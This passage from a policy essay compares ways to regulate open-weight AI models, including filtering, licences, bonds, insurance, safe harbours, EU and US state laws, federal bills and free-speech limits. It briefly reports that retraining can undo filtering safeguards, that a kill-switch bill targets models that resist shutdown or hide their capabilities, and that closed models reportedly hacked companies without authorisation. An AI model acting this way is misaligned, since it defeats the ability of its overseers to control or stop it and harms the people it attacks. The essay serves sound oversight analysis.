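As the tests of Evo 2 suggested, filtering is less reliable for models that work with genetic sequences. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained a filtered model further and found that this restored some of the abilities the filter was meant to prevent. Hacking skills are even harder to filter out, because they are mostly the skills of a good programmer, and removing them would ruin the model for programming, one of its main uses.

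A regulator could already make filtering a licence condition for biological knowledge in language models, provided the condition is narrow. The regulator could name the subjects the developer must filter out and have an independent team try to restore the knowledge with a stated budget of money, data and time. The model would pass if its scores stayed below a set level. No current method could support a broader condition requiring a published model to remain safe whatever people do to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by O'Brien, Casper and others, still lists durable safeguards as an unsolved problem.

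Passing such a test would be a reason to accept more risk, but not to skip the other tests. If filtering cut a dangerous model's harm from 100 to 20 and left a harmless model's benefit at 1, the highest acceptable chance that the model is dangerous would rise from 1.0% to 4.8%. This protection would weaken over time. If the cost of removing a safeguard halved every year, one that cost $1 million to remove at publication would cost $125,000 three years later. Only this design can put a safeguard in every copy, but the regulator cannot strengthen that safeguard after publication.

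### A licence for the developer

A regulator loses control of published copies, but the company that made them usually continues to exist. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover a developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. They expect about five to ten American companies to be at the frontier.

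They compare this with how governments regulate drugs and banks. Regulators mostly approve individual drugs, because a drug that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous through anything its manufacturer does later. A bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight by managing itself badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Hosted AI is more like banking. Published weights are like the drug because the developer can no longer change them, but what other people do can still make them more dangerous.

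Regulating the company also covers risks that a test of one model would miss. For example, a developer might fail to notice a spy on its staff, combine two models that are dangerous only together, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest developers could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities they find in any model they are training, storing or offering. The law would then not have to define when an altered model counts as new.

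They do not commit to a licence. The weakest option they describe would only require companies to disclose information, and the strongest would resemble nuclear regulation. Between the two, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer or hire independent auditors for its riskiest decisions.

Only a permission that includes a licence would restore much of the leverage a regulator loses on publication day, because the developer would still need the licence to run its hosted services and train its next model. A company like Meta, which published Muse Spark Open while keeping Muse Wonder closed, would have a lot to lose if it ignored an order to take down a download page or warn users. The regulator could also require evidence about closed models that might apply to similar open ones. It could not make the company repair copies already downloaded, and the licence would not prevent a wrong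 release unless it also required a check before publication.

A developer might try to avoid the spending threshold by splitting itself into several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, as they do in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious because so few companies are involved. A harder problem is a company that publishes a model and then gives up frontier research, since its spending would fall below the threshold while people went on using its weights. Duties to report dangers should therefore continue after a company falls below the threshold, just as the owner of a closed reactor must still answer to the NRC.

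Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that their approach would miss dangerous models from smaller developers, and say they have no very good answer if such models become common. Strict rules on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A US licence would also do little to constrain Z.ai or an anonymous group that alters someone else's model.

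### Bonds, insurance and safe harbours

A regulator can also require a developer to put up money as security before release. US coal companies must post a bond before they start mining, and they get it back after they have restored the land. An AI developer could likewise deposit a sum that it would lose if its published model caused certain kinds of serious harm. Unlike ordinary liability, a bond works even if the developer later goes bankrupt.

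Suppose a developer expects to gain $20 million from publishing a model and must post a bond of $500 million. If it would lose the bond whenever the model turned out to be dangerous, publishing would be profitable only if the chance of danger were below 20/500, or 4%. But investigators may fail to connect the harm to the model. If they succeed only one time in four, that threshold rises to 16%. Lowering the threshold to 1% would then require a bond of $8 billion, which hardly any developer could afford.

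A bond works better as security for duties the developer can perform, such as reporting new dangers and taking down the download page when ordered. In the earlier example, the developer would rather pay a $1 million fine than spend $50 million on compliance, and the regulator had a 50% chance of detecting disobedience. Adding a $100 million bond raises the expected cost of disobeying to 0.5 × $101 million, or $50.5 million, just enough to make the developer comply. A bond is one of the few ways to keep leverage over a developer that does not plan to make another model. The regulator loses that leverage when it returns the bond, so it should hold the money for years.

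Compulsory insurance would be cheaper for small developers. If the chance of a $500 million claim is 1%, an insurer would charge its average cost of $5 million plus expenses and profit. Since the insurer's money is at stake, it might demand better tests or refuse to cover a reckless developer. The developer should pay for many years of cover in advance, because it might otherwise stop paying after publication while copies remained in use.

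The nuclear industry shows how companies can share a risk that is too large for one insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owners of US nuclear plants carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all the owners contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to watch one another. But the Act caps the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers might bear the rest of a very large loss.

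Insurers would face the same lack of evidence as the regulator. They price car insurance using data on millions of past accidents, but there is almost no record of large disasters caused by open-weight models. One model could also lead to thousands of claims at once. If insurers refused to cover any capable open model, compulsory insurance would become a ban that no public authority had decided on, and it would wrongly block many models.

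A safe harbour would reward developers who meet set duties by protecting them from some claims for damages. These duties could include testing an altered version before release, publishing the results and reporting incidents afterwards. US copyright law already has a safe harbour for hosting sites, which can avoid damages for what their users upload if they promptly remove material after a valid complaint. This gives a site like GitHub a good reason to act on a notice like the one from Meta about LLaMA.

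Protection that a developer can lose gives the regulator some leverage after publication. With the same figures as before, the protection would have to be worth more than $99 million to make the developer comply. It will be worth much less if victims can rarely prove which model harmed them, because the developer then has few claims to fear. A safe harbour could still improve the evidence by rewarding developers for looking for dangers they might otherwise prefer not to find.

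Under a safe harbour, a developer could meet every duty and still publish a model that does great harm, leaving the victims without compensation. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting the regulator update the duties and by ending the protection for any developer that conceals a danger. They could also combine the safe harbour with insurance so that victims can claim compensation.

### How the designs compare

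The scores below are judgements, not measurements. A score of 0 means no real improvement on a single decision before release, and 3 means about as good as continuing oversight of a hosted model. Leverage means leverage over the developer or other licence holders once they have the weights or have published them.

| Design | Fewer costly mistakes | Better evidence | Leverage afterwards | Power over copies already out |
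|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service first | 2 | 2 | 0 | None |
| Weights for vetted users | 2 | 1 | 2 | Some, until a leak |
| Capability classes | 1 | 2 | 1 | None |
| Durable safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | None, but the safeguard stays in each copy until someone removes it |
| Licence for the developer | 1 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Bond or insurance | 1 | 1 | 2 | None |
| Safe harbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |

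## What current laws and bills require before and after release

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires developers to get official approval before publishing a model's weights. The laws enacted as of December 2026 mostly require developers to assess their own models, publish their findings and report serious incidents. Congress is considering several stronger bills, one of which would require developers to get permission before release.

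### The EU AI Act and the meaning of recall

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. These rules have applied to developers since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A developer that publishes the weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties.

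The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially important for models that the developer plans to release as open-source, because the rules may be harder to enforce after release. The legislators therefore recognised the problem of irreversibility, but they required developers to notify the Commission rather than get its permission before release.

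Article 93 gives the Commission its strongest power over models already on the market. It may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers during that dialogue binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

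A provider can in practice restrict, withdraw or recall a hosted model. It can restrict or withdraw published weights by closing their download page, but it is unclear what recalling them would mean, because the Act defines the term only for finished AI systems. By analogy, the Commission might ask a provider to warn known users, ask hosting sites to delete their copies and tell business customers to stop using the model. The Commission could hardly fine a provider for failing to retrieve files from people nobody can identify.

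National authorities have a separate power to order companies to withdraw or recall finished AI systems that present a risk, including products built on a published model. These orders would reach businesses that sell or use products openly in Europe, but not a criminal with a private copy.

The Act's incident rules also fit models poorly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines serious incidents in terms of AI systems, even though model developers have to report them. The Commission's guidelines extend the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording, but neither document is binding.

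### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties, including publishing a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every covered developer must publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model. "Deploy" includes letting other people copy or modify the model, so the law treats publishing weights like any other deployment.

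A developer can therefore publish the report and the weights at the same time. The report may help customers and researchers, but the state has no time to object before release. Developers that break the law face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the law protects employees who report dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

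After release, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Reporting is more useful for hosted models, because a developer that has published its weights may never hear of an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes another weakness, which is that the state laws tie their definitions of an incident to actual harm, such as death or injury, while a federal draft from June did not. An early warning would be most valuable if a thief copied a closed model's weights, but the state might learn of the theft only after someone was hurt.

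New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version of the bill would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer would still have been the first to judge whether a model did so.

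Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework before it published a model. But an annual audit may come months after the weights are published, so it would mainly affect the next release.

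### Voluntary review in Washington

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. A summary by the law firm Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), describes a voluntary scheme under which the government tests models against classified benchmarks and may get access for up to 30 days before release. A summary by another firm, Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, stresses that the order disclaims any authority to require licences or permits for AI models.

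*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It cites the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order and OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release, 12 days after the preview began.

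This arrangement resembles a release permission, but without published standards or a right of appeal. LawAI, a research institute, doubts the government's existing legal powers over models and thinks they lack due process. The government's demands have kept growing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

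### Why the review exempts open weights

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary reviews in early August but did not publish it. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said the framework would not apply to open-weight models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, also reports the exemption and says the White House had no plans to release the framework.

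The government reviews closed models before release, although their developers can still change or withdraw them, but it does not review models with published weights, which nobody can recall. This seems backwards, because testing before release should matter more for published weights, where the acceptable chance of danger is much lower than for a hosted model.

One reason for the exemption is that the best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, so a government with few expert testers might sensibly start with the closed models. Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the administration as trying to prevent serious security risks without regulating so heavily that the United States loses the technology race to China. A 30-day delay would burden American open-weight developers, while their Chinese competitors could ignore a voluntary American review. Industry had also argued against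 restrictions in July's open letter.

Recent incidents also drew attention to closed models. In *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the California congressman says that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. Such incidents justify reviewing these models without relying on predictions of future danger.

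These are good reasons to exempt weaker models, but not to exempt open ones as a class. If the concern is capability, the framework could exempt every model below a certain level, open or closed. As reported, it would let an American company publish the weights of a model as capable as Fable 5 without any review, but would require a review if the company kept the model on its own servers. No company has yet published the weights of a model that capable, and one that first offered the model as a hosted service might be reviewed then. But open models are only months behind, so the exemption could soon cover models with the hacking skills that led to the order.

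### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill is H.R. 9925 and was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Trahan has since revised it. The July text sets out in detail how a government could stop a model.

The bill would not require permission to release a model. Like California's law, it lets a developer publish its report and the model at the same time. It lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment and report, so a company that first hosted a model and later released its weights could not simply rely on the old report.

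The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would face continuing oversight. Each would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the company was adequately controlling catastrophic risks. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to comparing (1 − p)B with pH, except that the bill counts only disasters above a certain size, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

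The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse dangerous answers as adding little marginal risk merely by showing that another company's model gives them too. This would partly prevent each release from lowering the standard for the next.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict any frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with new written findings. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for the order. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff must meet the same standard when a licensee asks to lift the immediate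 effect of an order.

The Secretary could use this power before a dangerous publication only if they learned of it in time, and the bill does not require developers to give advance notice. A verification organisation might see the plan in a company's records, and would then have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July commentary from the Canary Institute, notes that these organisations would cover only about five companies. A smaller open-weight developer could publish a model before the Secretary knew about it.

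Even if the Secretary knew about a release in advance, an order might come too late. Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. With a hosted model, this delay would at worst allow a few more days of harm. But a developer about to publish weights could respond to the notice by uploading them, after which an order would achieve little. The bill lets the Secretary skip the notice if the danger is too imminent, and a planned publication of very dangerous weights ought to qualify.

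The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. Daily fines work well against a company that keeps a service running, but publishing a model may take only a day. The criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation is a better deterrent to publication because it applies to the executives who decide to publish.

An order would also apply to altered versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. That would probably include a hosting site that kept the developer's download page open after learning of the order. It would not include someone who had downloaded the file a month earlier, unless that person was working with the developer. Someone who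 retrained the copy might count as a frontier developer, since the bill counts the original training towards its computing threshold, but the Secretary would then need to find that person and issue another order.

*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for giving officials no subpoena or other investigative powers, so they would depend largely on what developers and their verifiers reported. It also points out that officials could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, even though a more efficient training method might make smaller models dangerous.

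The July text would have made Commerce's emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, ruling out another suspension under export-control law on those grounds. It would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws.

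### The duty to keep a kill switch

A legal duty to be able to shut a model down is easy to meet for a hosted service but hard to meet for open weights. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to build this ability before they trained a covered model. Open-model developers objected that they could not switch off other people's copies. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the duty to models that the developer still controlled, which made compliance possible only by excluding the copies that nobody could shut down.

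The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House in July, avoids the problem by covering only companies that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The computing power used to develop the model must also have cost more than $100 million. The bill would probably not cover a company that only posts weights for download, but it could cover a large cloud company that hosts the same weights.

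Under the House AI "kill switch" bill, covered companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. Ignoring a shutdown order could cost $20 million a day, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

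This bill would not create a check before release, because the order can come only after an incident. The incidents it lists mostly involve models that act against their developers' or operators' wishes, such as by resisting shutdown or hiding their capabilities. It is less clear when a criminal's deliberate use of a model that follows instructions would count. Some of the listed incidents don't require any victims, so the Secretary could act on a warning sign. The bill lets officials issue subpoenas and conduct on-site inspections, which the FRONTIER Act's July text does not.

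The Secretary would have to update the definition of a covered company every year and consider how developers make their weights available, which could bring publishers of weights under the bill. They would then owe a duty they could not perform, and their only lawful choice would be not to publish. Such a rule would ban open weights above the thresholds without anyone assessing the benefits and harms of a particular model. If legislators want that ban, they should enact it openly.

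### Bills that would add a gate

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring government testing of the most powerful models before they reached the market. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would run the programme, and developers who deployed without complying would face steep daily fines. Stan reported in September 2026 that Senate negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would override state AI laws.

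Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before they can release an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Approval before release would suit open weights better than an emergency order, because the developer would have to wait for an answer and the government would not have to discover the plan and act before the upload.

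The SAFE AI Act is a bipartisan proposal from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The proposal would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors had turned the outline into a discussion draft by 4 December. Like the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

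A release permission needs reliable tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal that would require evaluation before release but would not let the result block deployment. It also objects that the proposal's evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not exist yet. This second objection applies even more strongly to a release permission, because a poor test would then determine whether a model was released.

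None of these bills had become law by early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again in the next one.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

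The draft would require outside evaluators, but the evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim still considers its provisions on company security better than those in the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes. Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

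The draft makes sense for a company that had been through June's suspension, because a judge would protect it from an official acting out of spite. With a hosted model, the public might suffer some days of extra harm while the court considered the case. If a developer were about to publish a model's weights, a slow case would let it do so irreversibly before the ruling, unless the court could stop publication while it heard the arguments.

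| Measure | Required before release | What officials must establish to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and notice for the largest models | The Commission must consider the step necessary and appropriate |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A published report, at the latest on release | Commerce must have adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut down a hosted model | Homeland Security must determine that an incident has occurred |
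| Anthropic's leaked draft | Assessment by outside evaluators | Commerce must persuade a court |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval | Officials can withhold approval |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose testers think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Under a release permission, a regulator could refuse release because the developer had not shown that the model was safe enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to argue that a 10% chance amounted to an imminent catastrophic risk. That requirement is reasonable for a service that the Secretary can still stop next month, but it is too strict for weights, since a 10% chance was ten times the acceptable limit in the earlier example.

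None of the bills clearly varies the burden of proof by type of release, but a law could. It could require the developer to show that publishing the weights of a highly capable model was acceptable, and require the government to justify suspending a hosted model.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

An American law that required permission to publish weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking until an official or a judge agrees. A government can usually punish unlawful speech afterwards, but a licence requirement lets officials suppress speech before anyone hears it.

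Whether weights are speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Hardly anyone reads weights to learn what their author thinks. Yet they also conclude that restricting the open release of models would be an administrative prior restraint. The two views are compatible if blocking a model also blocks protected speech that people would produce with it, and Mark and Scher think the text a language model generates is probably protected.

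Courts have faced a similar question about software. In the 1990s, US export rules required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. A panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in 1999 that this requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the court reached a final decision. In 2001, another federal appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

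The second case helps a regulator more, because a rule about whether a model can help build a weapon targets the model's function, not any opinion. Opponents can reply that programmers read source code and AI researchers study weights, so publishing them communicates something to experts. They can also point to the risk of abuse. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly make release conditional on changes to what a model says. A rule that let officials refuse a model for its political answers would be much harder to defend than one limited to weapons and hacking.

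If courts treat a release permission as a restraint on speech, the main precedent for its procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. The Court held that a censor must carry the burden of proof and either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. A judge must then decide promptly. Vagle likewise argues for building free-speech protections into any licensing regime. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn a restriction, and it would extend these protections to open-weight models.

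Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* rules, which is why safety advocates dislike it. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let a provisional order run for up to 45 days before ordinary court review, though a developer could still raise constitutional claims. A release permission could come closer to *Freedman* if the law kept the weights private during a short review, say 30 days, and then required the regulator to approve the release or seek a court order. The developer would lose a month, but the government could argue its case before the weights were public.

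Courts have occasionally allowed a prior restraint because of an extreme danger. In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction, partly because wrongly allowing publication could have caused irreversible harm. The government dropped the case about six months later, after others had published similar information.
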